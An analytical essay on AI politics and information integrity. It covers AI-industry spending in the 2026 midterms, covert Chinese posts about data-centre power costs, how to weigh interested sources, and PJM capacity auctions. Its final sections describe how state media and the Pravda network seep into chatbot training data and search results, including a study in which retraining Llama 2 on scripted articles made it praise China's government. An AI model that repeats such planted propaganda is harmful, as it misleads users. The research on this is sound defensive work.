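Democrats did well almost everywhere in November and won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races. The Connector's *The Democrats Who Weren’t Supposed to Win* (2026) describes Democrats who won with almost no resources. One of them, Lakesha Womack, had spent $55,000 by mid-October and ran no television ads, but beat a North Carolina congressman who had spent nearly $2 million, in a district Trump had won by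 14 points. The article picks out extreme cases, so it doesn't show that money never matters, but such a large national swing can easily hide the effect of advertising.

Primaries are a better test because voters can't simply choose their usual party. The AI groups also spent most of their money there. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites The Intercept's figure of $50.7 million for the two main networks.

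But the primary results are inconsistent. Valerie Foushee narrowly won hers in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million of help from a Public First group. Alex Bores lost his in New York even though, by NDTV Profit's figures, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent opposing him. The attacks may have been more effective than the praise, or voters may have preferred another candidate for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers would need similar races in which the groups spent different amounts for reasons unrelated to the candidates' chances. Such races are rare because strategists consider those chances when deciding where to spend.

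Helping a candidate win also doesn't determine what the candidate does next. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

Polling is also ambiguous on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation. But a voter can call several issues major, and HR NEWS notes that voters in pre-election polls didn't rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote.

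Local votes on data centres gave a clearer result. Roark says in *It's Time for a Better Vision for American AI Leadership* that voters favoured tighter restrictions in 40 of 41 ballot contests across 10 states. These were real decisions, but Gallup had already found in March that most Americans opposed local data centres, so the results can be explained without a late campaign.

### Influence without persuasion

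A campaign can affect a decision by changing what people have in mind when they make it. No Democratic election ad mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news article drawing on Politico's reporting. The ads probably turned few people against data centres, since most people already opposed them, but they may have made that opposition a bigger factor in how people voted.

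The industry may itself have helped put AI on the agenda. According to the same article, the industry's 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, provoked consumer groups, AI engineers and policy veterans to form an unusual coalition against it.

Fake accounts can also make an opinion look more popular than it is, which may embolden people who share it and discourage people who don't. But the operators who posed as Americans angry about data centres gave a fairly accurate impression of public opinion, since about seven in ten Americans agreed with them. The tactic would be more deceptive on a question where opinion is evenly divided or hasn't been polled. Researchers could measure its effect by asking people to guess how many of their neighbours hold a view, before and after they see the posts.

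A campaign that persuades nobody can still do harm when someone exposes it. Eady and colleagues warn that foreign campaigns may succeed by provoking a domestic reaction to the interference itself. Roth fears that people with valid criticisms of AI will keep quiet to avoid being called foreign agents or their dupes. He points out that Alethea studied opposition to data centres, so its findings are no reason to dismiss other criticism of AI, such as the complaint that it perpetuates inequality. DiResta thinks that some people on the left made this mistake after 2016, when they blamed "Russian bots" for genuine American opposition. Neither Roth nor DiResta measures how many people have fallen silent, so this worry is reasonable but unproven.

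### What would settle the question

X could answer most of the questions about the Chinese accounts by giving independent researchers the posts, their dates, and the number of views from real users in each county. Researchers could then check whether opposition grew faster in places where more people saw the posts. They would still have to consider that the operators may have targeted places where people were already angry. If they also surveyed the same users over time, as Eady and colleagues did, they could look for changes in individual opinions.

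An experiment would give a clearer answer. Nobody can ethically run a fake foreign campaign to test whether it works, but groups that advertise openly could easily test their own ads. Build American AI, for instance, could have chosen at random which towns saw its data centre ads first, and paid an independent pollster to survey residents in both sets of towns before and after the first ads ran.

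With 71% of residents opposed, the survey would need about 32,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change, and about 1,300 for a five-point change. It would need more people if researchers randomly assigned whole towns rather than individuals, because neighbours tend to have similar opinions.

A much cheaper experiment could test whether exposing a campaign discredits real opponents. Researchers could show half the participants an article about residents protesting against a data centre, and the other half the same article with one sentence added, accurately reporting that fake Chinese accounts had posted on the subject. If the second group took the residents less seriously, exposing the campaign would have harmed the residents even though hardly anyone had seen the fake accounts' posts.

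## Whether a claim from an interested source is less likely to be true

Readers commit the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim because of its source, when they take residents less seriously because fake accounts shared their complaint. A household's bill is the same whoever posts about it. On this view, a speaker's motive is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. A security company may profit from reporting a flaw in a program, but that profit doesn't affect whether the flaw exists.

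Others reply that motive predicts which evidence people produce and publish. A company chooses which studies to pay for, and a campaign group chooses which incidents to publicise. A reader who ignores this mistakes a selection of the evidence for all of it, as the policy makers do in Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist model.

The two views are compatible. Finding a motive for a claim does not refute it, but a motive does change how much the speaker's word should count. This matters most when readers have no other evidence.

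### How much an interested source's word is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is dangerous in some specific way. A group that campaigns about this danger then announces that it is real. The reader estimates that the group would say so 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the initial odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. This gives odds of 0.51, which is a probability of about 34%.

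Now suppose the model's developer admits the danger, even though doing so will reduce its sales. The reader thinks the developer would admit it 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 4.3 and the reader's belief to about 81%. The table adds an independent tester and a developer that can also gain from alarm.

| Source | Reports the danger if it is real | Reports it if it isn't | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
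|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Independent tester | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Developer that only loses by admitting it | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| Developer that also gains from alarm | 50% | 25% | 46% | 22% |

The campaign group's announcement still slightly raises the reader's belief in the claim. So an interested party doesn't make a claim less likely to be true by repeating it, although the claim is less likely to be true than if an independent tester had made it. A statement would lower the reader's belief only if the speaker were more likely to make it if it were false than if it were true, and few speakers are.

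A group that nearly always finds a danger gives readers more information when it reports none than when it reports one. If it reports none, a reader who thought the danger 30% likely should lower that estimate to about 10%.

AI developers are hard to place in this table because critics disagree about whether a warning costs them sales or advertises their power. A reader who suspects advertising should end up closer to 46% than to 81%. A decision that clearly costs money, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder to explain as advertising.

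All these percentages are guesses, and sensible readers could disagree about them. They also apply only when the speaker's word is the only evidence. If the campaign group publishes a test that anyone can repeat, readers can judge the test itself, and the group's motive matters mainly because the group may have left out other tests.

### When silence is evidence

The economist Paul Milgrom explained in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) why silence can reveal what an interested party knows. He considered a seller who can either prove a product's quality or say nothing, but can't fake the proof.

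Suppose five AI companies have tested their safeguards and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Customers know these scores but not which company got which. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each company scored the average, 50. The companies with 90 and 70 scored above that, so they publish. The other three average 30, so the company with 50 publishes as well. The remaining two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes. Customers can then work out that the silent company scored 10.

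This works only if customers know that the company has a result. Suppose five more companies never ran the test, and customers can't tell which ones they are. Their safeguards would also average 50. The companies with 30 and 10 can now avoid being identified by staying silent, because a customer's best estimate for a silent company is about 41. Requiring every company to run the test would expose them again, even if publishing stayed optional.

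By the same reasoning, the Chinese internet regulator cited no test of Nvidia's H20 chip when it claimed the chip had a backdoor, and this counts against the claim. It would count more heavily if outsiders knew that the regulator had run a test.

### Sponsored research

The best evidence on whether sponsorship shifts results comes from medicine, where researchers can compare many studies of similar products. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, found that studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results and conclusions more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. The usual checks on the quality of a study's methods didn't explain the difference.

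This doesn't show that the sponsored results were false. A manufacturer may pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work. It can also compare its drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. In each case the published results could be accurate and still give doctors too favourable an impression.

Research on AI can go wrong in the same way, so when a company pays for a study of its own product, readers should look at the choice of question as well as the calculations. They might check what the researchers compared, which years they covered, and whether anyone had committed to publishing the result before knowing it.

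### How a capacity auction can raise bills

The claim that data centres raise household electricity bills is a good test case because covert Chinese accounts spread it, the industry disputes it, and much of the evidence is public. The accounts focused on capacity auctions, which PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses to pay power stations for being available in a future year. Customers pay for the electricity itself separately.

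PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes the process, which in simplified form has four steps:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand for a year that begins in June, and adds a reserve in case power stations fail.
2. Owners of power stations offer capacity at a price.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough.
4. Everyone whose offer it accepted receives the same price, which the last offers needed largely determine.

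Suppose that PJM needs 100 units and can get them all for $50 or less each. It pays $50 for each, or $5,000 in total. If data centres raise the requirement to 110 units and the last ten cost $200 each, PJM has to pay $200 for each of the 110, or $22,000. Demand has risen by 10% and the total cost has more than quadrupled. The original customers' share goes from $5,000 to $20,000, although they use no more than before.

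Something similar happened in PJM's real auctions. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, estimated how much the data centres' existing and forecast demand had added to each auction.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total value of the auction | Monitor's estimate for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not included |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $16.6 billion over these two years |
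| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | (see above) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Data centres account for 46% of the total value of the last four auctions, according to figures that the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, gave the trade publication Utility Dive. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) concludes that the price cap on the last three auctions prevented larger spikes in each.

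Utility Dive reports that data centres that don't exist yet account for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction. If developers cancel them, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

The auction totals also overstate what customers pay. PJM points out that the auction price doesn't affect customers whose suppliers own power stations or have long-term contracts.

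### From the auction to the household

The effect on the total wholesale price is more useful for understanding household bills. Suppliers pay this price before adding the cost of local wires and their other expenses. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) calculates that each megawatt-hour cost $116.53 in the first seven months of 2026 and would have cost $106.05 without the data centres' effect on capacity charges. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 more a month if its supplier passed on the full difference.

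The monitor calls the $10.48 difference a 9.0% increase, but that is its share of the higher price. Measured from the lower price, the increase is 9.9%. The choice of base matters much more in the 2027/28 auction, where the same $6.5 billion is 40% of the total or a 65.5% increase. Campaigners could use the larger percentage and developers the smaller without either of them lying.

The $10.48 may understate the full effect. Utility Dive (2026) notes that the figure excludes any increases data centres caused in electricity or transmission prices, and Bowring says such increases have occurred.

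But data centres were only part of the reason for higher prices. The wholesale cost was $36.96 (46%) higher than in the same months of 2025. Even if none of the $10.48 was already in the 2025 price, it could explain only 28% of that rise, and energy prices contributed much more.

Power was especially expensive in January, at $191 per megawatt-hour compared with $85 in March, and the month ended with a severe winter storm. The monitor also blames penalty prices, which PJM applies when a power line exceeds its limit. These penalties caused 45% of the rise in energy prices in the first half of the year, and fuel caused 35%. PJM can trigger a penalty by lowering a line's limit, and the monitor thinks PJM was wrong to do so about 94% of the time.

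Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) gave much less weight to these other causes. It reported that prices had jumped in the first quarter "due to rampant demand from data centers". The 76% is right, but it is an increase in the wholesale cost, not in people's bills. The monitor's monthly figures also show that the entire capacity charge, whatever caused it, averaged about $18 in those three months, less than a third of the $58.75 increase. Data centres may also have pushed up energy prices, but hardly enough to explain the rest of the increase in a quarter that included the storm.

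Bloomberg had no obvious reason to help opponents of data centres, so its article is a reminder that disinterested sources make mistakes as well.

### Why the answer depends on the region

Much of the cost of electricity is for power stations and wires, which cost about the same however much people use them. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on these and sells a million megawatt-hours, or $100 for each megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 100,000 megawatt-hours and the utility has capacity to spare, the cost per megawatt-hour falls to about $91. If the utility has to spend another $20 million a year to serve the data centre, it rises to about $109.

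Growing demand for electricity has mostly not come with higher prices so far. *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, finds that the two have rarely coincided where supply is adequate. *Caught in the Current* (2026), from the research company Rhodium Group, reports that demand growth has coincided with lower prices nationally. But it also concludes that proposed data centres have already raised prices in PJM's region and contributed to a shortage of grid equipment. That shortage could raise costs for utilities far from any data centre.

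Writing for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, Wiser (2025) summed up the evidence in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* as "It could go either way". Utility Dive (2026) reports later figures from the laboratory showing that average US electricity rates rose 2.6% more than inflation between 2024 and 2025, but were still only 3% above their 2019 level after inflation. Such a small change in the national average can hide a large increase in one region.

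The period the data cover matters as much as the region. EPRI, the utilities' research group, based its reassuring finding on data that end in 2024, before PJM's first very expensive capacity year began in June 2025.

### The industry's reply

The industry's main reply is that many things push up electricity rates, and that people shouldn't blame data centres just because they are growing while rates rise. Beer and colleagues, whose review the Data Center Coalition paid for, call for a "more nuanced, evidence-based assessment". They are right that a higher bill isn't enough to identify the cause, since storm damage and ageing equipment raise costs even in places without data centres.

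A data centre company could also object to the monitor's method. In the example with 110 units, removing any ten units of demand would bring the price back to $50, whether they belonged to data centres or to air conditioners. The monitor chose to remove the data centres, which is reasonable when explaining a price rise, because the air conditioners were already there. PJM attributes the growth in its latest demand forecast largely to very large new customers.

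The companies have a stronger argument about supply. The latest auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's target, and new or expanded power stations added only 525 megawatts. The New Jersey investigation found that uncertainty was discouraging investors from building more. The uncertainty is partly about how fast data centres will grow and partly about PJM's plans to change the market's rules. If PJM had made it easier to build power stations, the same data centres would have raised prices less.

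Several technology companies have also pledged to pay for the power their data centres need. Bowring told Utility Dive that they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because everybody buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Under his plan, the companies would bear the cost if their forecasts were too high.

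The industry-funded review contains some of the most persuasive evidence against the industry. Beer and colleagues mention a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after their first data centre arrived. They also analysed the change in PJM's capacity price between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions, and attributed at least part of it to growing demand, mainly from data centres. A consultancy working for data centre companies would seldom write that if it weren't true. The claim therefore deserves more weight than it would if it came from a group that opposes data centres, just as the developer's admission counted for more than the campaign group's alarm.

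### A true claim from a fake account

The Chinese operators' message about capacity prices and household bills was broadly correct for many people in PJM's region, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole country. OpenAI wrote that the accounts were "claiming" that data centres raised prices for average families. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) objected that prices really had gone up, citing a figure of "up to 267%" for areas near data centres, though that is the figure for the most extreme place and not a typical one.

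The posts were therefore closer to malinformation than to disinformation, but that label depends on who is posting and why. A retired teacher in Maryland and an operator in China could post the same sentence about the same auction. The teacher's post would be an ordinary complaint, while the operator's would be malinformation if he meant to do harm. Capacity in Maryland would cost the same either way, so exposing the operator can't settle the question about bills.

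Exposure of a source should change a reader's mind in one situation, when the reader has already counted its posts as independent evidence. Suppose a reader starts at 30% and sees three posts that seem to come from three independent Americans. If each post doubles the odds, the reader's belief rises to about 77%. If the reader then learns that one operator wrote all three and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the reader should go back to 30%. Going lower would be a mistake, because the posts are no evidence either way.

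A hostile government probably spreads whatever claims serve its purposes, and true claims often do. Readers who think a claim is less likely to be true because such a government spreads it are assuming that the government prefers lies. Alethea told Richards that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, "likely because they have realized they do not need to". Richards gives the example of apparently pro-Russian accounts that reposted thermal images of data centres from a broadcast by PBS, the American public television network.

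### What a reader can check

Readers can often test a claim without deciding whether they trust the person making it, and a good first step is to check whether the data are open. PJM (2025) says the monitor publishes the monthly wholesale cost as a spreadsheet, so anyone can compare January with March before accepting that data centres caused the whole rise. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) comes with public tools for looking up prices and utilities' spending. If someone quotes a number but won't release the data behind it, readers have to rely on that person's word.

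A repeatable test is better still, particularly if somebody with the opposite interest can run it. Developers can check the claim that DeepSeek's models are easy to hijack by downloading the models and testing them. An outsider would find it harder to rerun a capacity auction, which requires the individual offers from power stations. PJM, like the monitor, has those offers, so it could publish its own estimate of the data centres' effect next to the monitor's.

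Independent funding helps, but few sources are fully independent. The US Department of Energy, which paid for Wiser's work, is part of an administration that wants more data centres. Bowring doesn't sell data centres, but his estimates support an auction plan he is promoting. Readers can instead look for facts that sources with opposing interests accept. For example, both the monitor and the industry's consultants accept that growing demand from data centres helped to raise PJM's capacity prices.

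The last check is whether the speaker has made a prediction that could fail. The monitor predicts that its total for data centres, now $29.4 billion, "will continue to grow" until PJM deals with the problem. The figure is a running total, so any amount the next auction adds, however small, would make it grow.

PJM has set itself a harder test by promising, in its *Load Adjustment Accuracy Report* (2026), to compare its data centre forecasts with actual demand every May. The first comparison covers July 2025, though it may include some large customers other than data centres. If PJM keeps to this schedule, the report due in May 2028 should show whether the data centres behind that $6.2 billion were using power by July 2027.

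## How open and state-controlled information systems differ

In an open information ecosystem, anyone may publish, and the state doesn't direct what the media, platforms and researchers say. This openness lets anyone compare PJM's forecasts with actual demand if PJM publishes both. It also lets a foreign influence operator take an alarming number from the same reports and post it under a false name.

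Some people conclude that openness is a weakness. Chinese operators could join the American argument about data centres without inventing anything, because American reporters had already written the stories. Americans who wanted to start the same argument in China would have to get past Chinese censors.

Others reply that open countries catch false claims and covert campaigns. Kevin O'Leary admitted within seven weeks that he had no evidence for his accusation about Chinese money, and Darren Linvill needed only saved posts and a hashtag to show how little attention the fake accounts had received. But this work depends on people and data, some of which the US has lost.

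### What people need to know in each system

*Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (Farrell and Schneier, 2018) explains why the same methods can strengthen one kind of government and weaken another. It treats a country as an information system with weak points that an attacker can exploit. It distinguishes common political knowledge, which people broadly agree on, from contested political knowledge, which they disagree about. Democracies and autocracies need opposite mixtures of the two.

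| | Stable democracy | Stable autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who will be in charge in the long run | Contested, because elections decide | Common knowledge |
| Who the political groups are and how much support they have | Common knowledge | Contested, so that opponents can't find one another |
| Most dangerous attack | Making people doubt elections, or doubt that other citizens are real | Showing people how many others oppose the government |

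*Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), a summary of the argument, gives the example of Tunisia before the Arab Spring. The government required everyone to support it in public, so people who hated it couldn't tell how many others did too. Facebook let them find out and then organise demonstrations. In Russia, the government benefits when nobody knows which parties and voices are genuine. The same confusion would damage a democracy, where voters have to know who is arguing for what.

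If the theory is right, any harm from the covert Chinese posts about electricity bills would come mainly from confusion about who was arguing. The arguments themselves did little harm, since democracies are supposed to debate who pays for the grid. Residents who suspect that their neighbours are bots, or that Beijing pays them, lose the trust in one another that a democracy needs, whether a Chinese contractor or an American investor planted the suspicion. Farrell and Schneier want governments to treat such attacks by insiders as seriously as attacks by foreigners. By that standard, O'Leary's accusation and the fake "John Doomer" activist may have done more damage than the Chinese posts, which hardly anyone read.

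The theory classifies threats but doesn't measure how much doubt a democracy can survive. *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, a later paper by the same authors, calls their first account "necessarily limited". The theory also has little to do with whether a technical claim is true, since a government can be stable while its officials believe something false about a chip.

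### China's controls

China's government fits the autocratic pattern fairly well, but it does much more than delete posts. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that covers both public bodies and private companies and now uses powerful AI. Fortune (2023) reports that Xi Jinping called for stronger "public opinion guidance" in December 2023, on the day China published new censorship guidelines. A couple in Henan had already lost their social media accounts after videos of their attempts to get a deposit back from a property developer spread widely. Index on Censorship says the censors police "gloomy emotions" as well as dissent.

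The state also tells newspapers what to print. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. Both party and commercial newspapers carried these articles, so a reader who compared two newspapers might have read the same script twice.

Private companies help with this work. Alibaba built Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi's political thought through approved articles, reportedly in coordination with the party's Publicity Department. The contractor that OpenAI caught posting about American data centres also worked for provincial governments. Officials can therefore have opinion work done by people they don't employ, but neither arrangement shows that Beijing approves each message.

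### Talking about AI and jobs

People in China can nevertheless say that AI frightens them. Elowen Wu, an economics graduate, asked "Will I be replaced by AI?" on the social media platform Xiaohongshu, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, let the Associated Press use his name in *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026). His boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders, and two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues.

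Chinese experts also disagree publicly about how badly AI will hurt workers and who should pay for the harm. The scholar Cai Fang expects the youngest and oldest workers to suffer most, because AI makes entry-level skills less valuable and many older people already struggle with digital tools, Global Neighbours reports. Experts connected with the labour ministry think new AI jobs could match or exceed the number lost, according to Geopolitechs. Liu Qingfeng, who founded the AI company iFlytek, has called for a special insurance fund for people whom AI puts out of work, Lawfare notes. None of them, however, questions whether China should push ahead with AI.

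Officials have become more worried as well. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked about a dozen influential people in the field to rank seven risks over the coming decade. In early 2024 they ranked employment sixth, he reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. In early 2026 they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other options, which included catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific", but official documents changed in the same direction. A 2024 safety framework mentioned only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment", while the 2025 version predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

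The Chinese government is also concerned about public anxiety over AI. In March 2026 the People's Daily published a commentary on why AI wasn't stealing people's "rice bowls", meaning their livelihoods. Another state newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, argued that "technological anxiety must also be controllable". It called on platforms to stop promoting posts that tell people they will fall behind without AI, and on technology companies to stop overhyping their products and ignoring security risks. Many American critics of the industry would agree with that advice, but they cannot make a platform follow it.

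### How a complaint reaches the government

In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The complaint became one of the top subjects on Chinese social media after a Baidu driverless taxi hit a pedestrian. Several people in China's AI policy community told Sheehan that the episode had made officials take job losses seriously.

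The official tone changed more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that the state news agency Xinhua once compared opponents of self-driving cars to a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine. State outlets later began describing fear of automation as a legitimate problem. A Beijing arbitration panel in December 2025 and a Hangzhou court in April 2026 decided that a company can't dismiss someone merely because AI can do the job more cheaply. The authorities publicised both decisions as "representative cases".

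Public alarm about an AI risk can therefore change policy in China without an election. But the authorities choose which cases to publicise, and they treat organised workers very differently from anxious individuals. When workers in Shenzhen tried to form an independent union in 2018, some went to jail. Farrell and Schneier's theory would roughly predict this, since union members can see how many others would act with them.

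People in China can criticize Chinese AI products too, probably most safely after officials have done so. State media switched from celebrating AI companions to writing about protecting children after the Shanghai authorities disciplined one of the apps, Dream Island, over sexual content that could harm minors. A Chinese engineer who disputed an official warning, such as the one about Nvidia's H20 chip, would presumably take a greater risk.

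Outsiders have trouble checking even simple facts in such a system. Someone told Sheehan that Wuhan's taxi drivers had paralysed the driverless taxis by repeatedly booking and cancelling them. He found no record of it online and couldn't tell whether the story was a rumour or the censors had removed every trace. The lack of any report would be good evidence that it didn't happen in a country with a free press, but it is weak evidence in China.

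ChinaTalk found that complaints about the spread of data centres or their water use barely appear on the Chinese internet. Censors may remove some, but China is also building far fewer AI data centres than the US. Chinese homeowners have little power to stop one, because the state owns urban land and village leaders often make deals for rural land without consulting residents. A student who interviewed people in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, mostly found indifference. One common answer was that the buildings had "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us".

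A foreign government trying to inflame opposition to a project in China would find little to exploit. Americans are easier to stir up over such projects partly because they can block them, and few would give up that power to make Chinese propaganda less effective.

### The Pentagon's websites

The US has run covert campaigns of its own. In August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika described a network of well over 100 accounts connected to the Pentagon. The operators used AI-generated faces and false news outlets, and sometimes spread wild rumours, including a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Almost nobody responded to the posts.

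A newer group of websites has reached far more people. The Intercept reported on two of them, and *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) followed up and found five more, aimed at readers in the Middle East, Latin America, Ukraine and elsewhere. The first two websites disclose US government funding but don't mention the military, and their social media profiles didn't disclose the funding. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the Pentagon's original programme, is paying for Google advertisements for all seven. DiResta accepts that this doesn't prove who gives the orders or controls the articles.

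Entorno Diario, the Latin American site, got more than 56 million views on X from 227 posts on its Spanish account, or nearly 250,000 per post. Its English account posted similar material 135 times and got 2,426 views, or 18 per post. Paid promotion by the site's operators is the most likely explanation for the gap, but X has no full public archive of advertisements that would confirm it.

Most of what Entorno Diario published was accurate. About 70% of the 553 articles DiResta recovered mentioned China or Chinese organisations, and none seemed to show China's role in the region favourably. She checked 42 articles closely, with help from two AI models, and found one major factual error. The slant came from the stories the site chose and the connections it implied. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company that was two years late in building a hospital, on the grounds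 that the victim had to go to another hospital further away.

The Chinese accounts that posted real news stories about electricity prices used much the same method. DiResta doesn't report any campaign about AI risk on the American sites, although Entorno Diario regularly covered surveillance technology. The US government is clearly willing to spread selected facts about a rival while obscuring its own role.

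The case also supports the argument for openness, since an American university and American journalists exposed their own country's military. A Chinese university would have much more to fear from publishing such a report about China's military. But exposure was slow. The two sites that The Intercept identified in April 2026 had been running since 2023.

### Who is left to check

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of influence operations between 2019 and 2024, no longer exists. DiResta, who helped lead its research, blames political pressure from people who denied the result of the 2020 election. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority expire. The Trump administration shut its successor office in April 2025.

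Republican critics accused the observatory and the centre of helping to censor Americans. DiResta replies that the centre sent her project only 15 tips relevant to the 2020 election, that researchers thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and that none contained a request to remove anything. She is defending her own work, but she links to the documents, so readers can check. The critics' general concern is reasonable, because a company may feel pressured by a message that originates with the government even if nobody asks for a deletion. That would justify publishing every such message, but not ending the study of foreign propaganda.

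Platforms have cut back as well. The New York Times reporter Steven Lee Myers writes in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that Meta and other companies reduced their safety teams under Republican pressure. X had largely stopped sharing information about influence networks by early 2024. The Stanford researchers found that accounts Meta had already identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China. In 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts from networks it removed, but X no longer does this.

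AI companies are doing some of the work instead. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI opened an election monitoring centre involving scores of people, and Anthropic set up its first "war room". The companies can see when someone uses their chatbots to plan a campaign, which no university could. But OpenAI has a financial interest in the argument about data centres, and outsiders can't repeat its investigations.

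Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved, independent researchers access to data that isn't public. The research has to be about systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, so someone studying American opinion on data centres might not qualify. The US has no comparable right of access, and researchers there depend mostly on what companies are willing to share.

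### How the open web feeds chatbots

Chatbots depend on the open web because developers train the underlying models on enormous collections of web pages, and many chatbots also search the web before answering. A government can influence the training data without knowing anything about AI, by publishing a great deal of free text and deleting what contradicts it.

Waight and colleagues showed how this could happen with Chinese state media. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training data, for long passages that matched the scripted articles or the Xuexi Qiangguo app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, reaching 24% for some terms. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government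 or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matches in the data.

They then trained Llama 2, a small model, further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

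Developers don't disclose what they train commercial chatbots on, so the evidence about these chatbots is less direct. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language, and found that models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They acknowledge that either result could have other causes, but all six of their studies support the same conclusion. They think the influence has been unintentional so far.

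The researchers originally tested models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the team, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media much more often, though larger models may just memorise more of everything. The team also notes that companies and interest groups could influence models in the same way if they published enough text. For example, a trade association that put hundreds of free reports about AI on the web could affect later chatbots' answers about AI risk, but the team did not test this.

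### The Pravda network

A group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat the network's false claims. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that they did so 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez argued that the network was targeting AI systems instead of human readers, a tactic other researchers call "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

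Critics dispute both the number and the explanation. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), researchers asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Another explanation for such answers is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot that searches the web may find only the propaganda.

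The pattern of citations supports them. Three of the 13 questions concerned broad claims that major news organisations had already debunked, and the other ten were narrower. All 34 answers that cited the Pravda network were responses to the narrower questions. If the citations had been spread evenly, about eight would have come from the broad ones. But 416 answers to 13 questions are much weaker evidence than answers to 416 different questions, and the researchers call their study preliminary.

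The 5% and the 33% aren't directly comparable either, because only five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard. The critics also say that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions and that it confused answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But according to The Decoder, NewsGuard counted these separately and found that 33.5% of answers repeated the claim and 48.2% identified it as disinformation. Publishing the questions and answers would show who is right.

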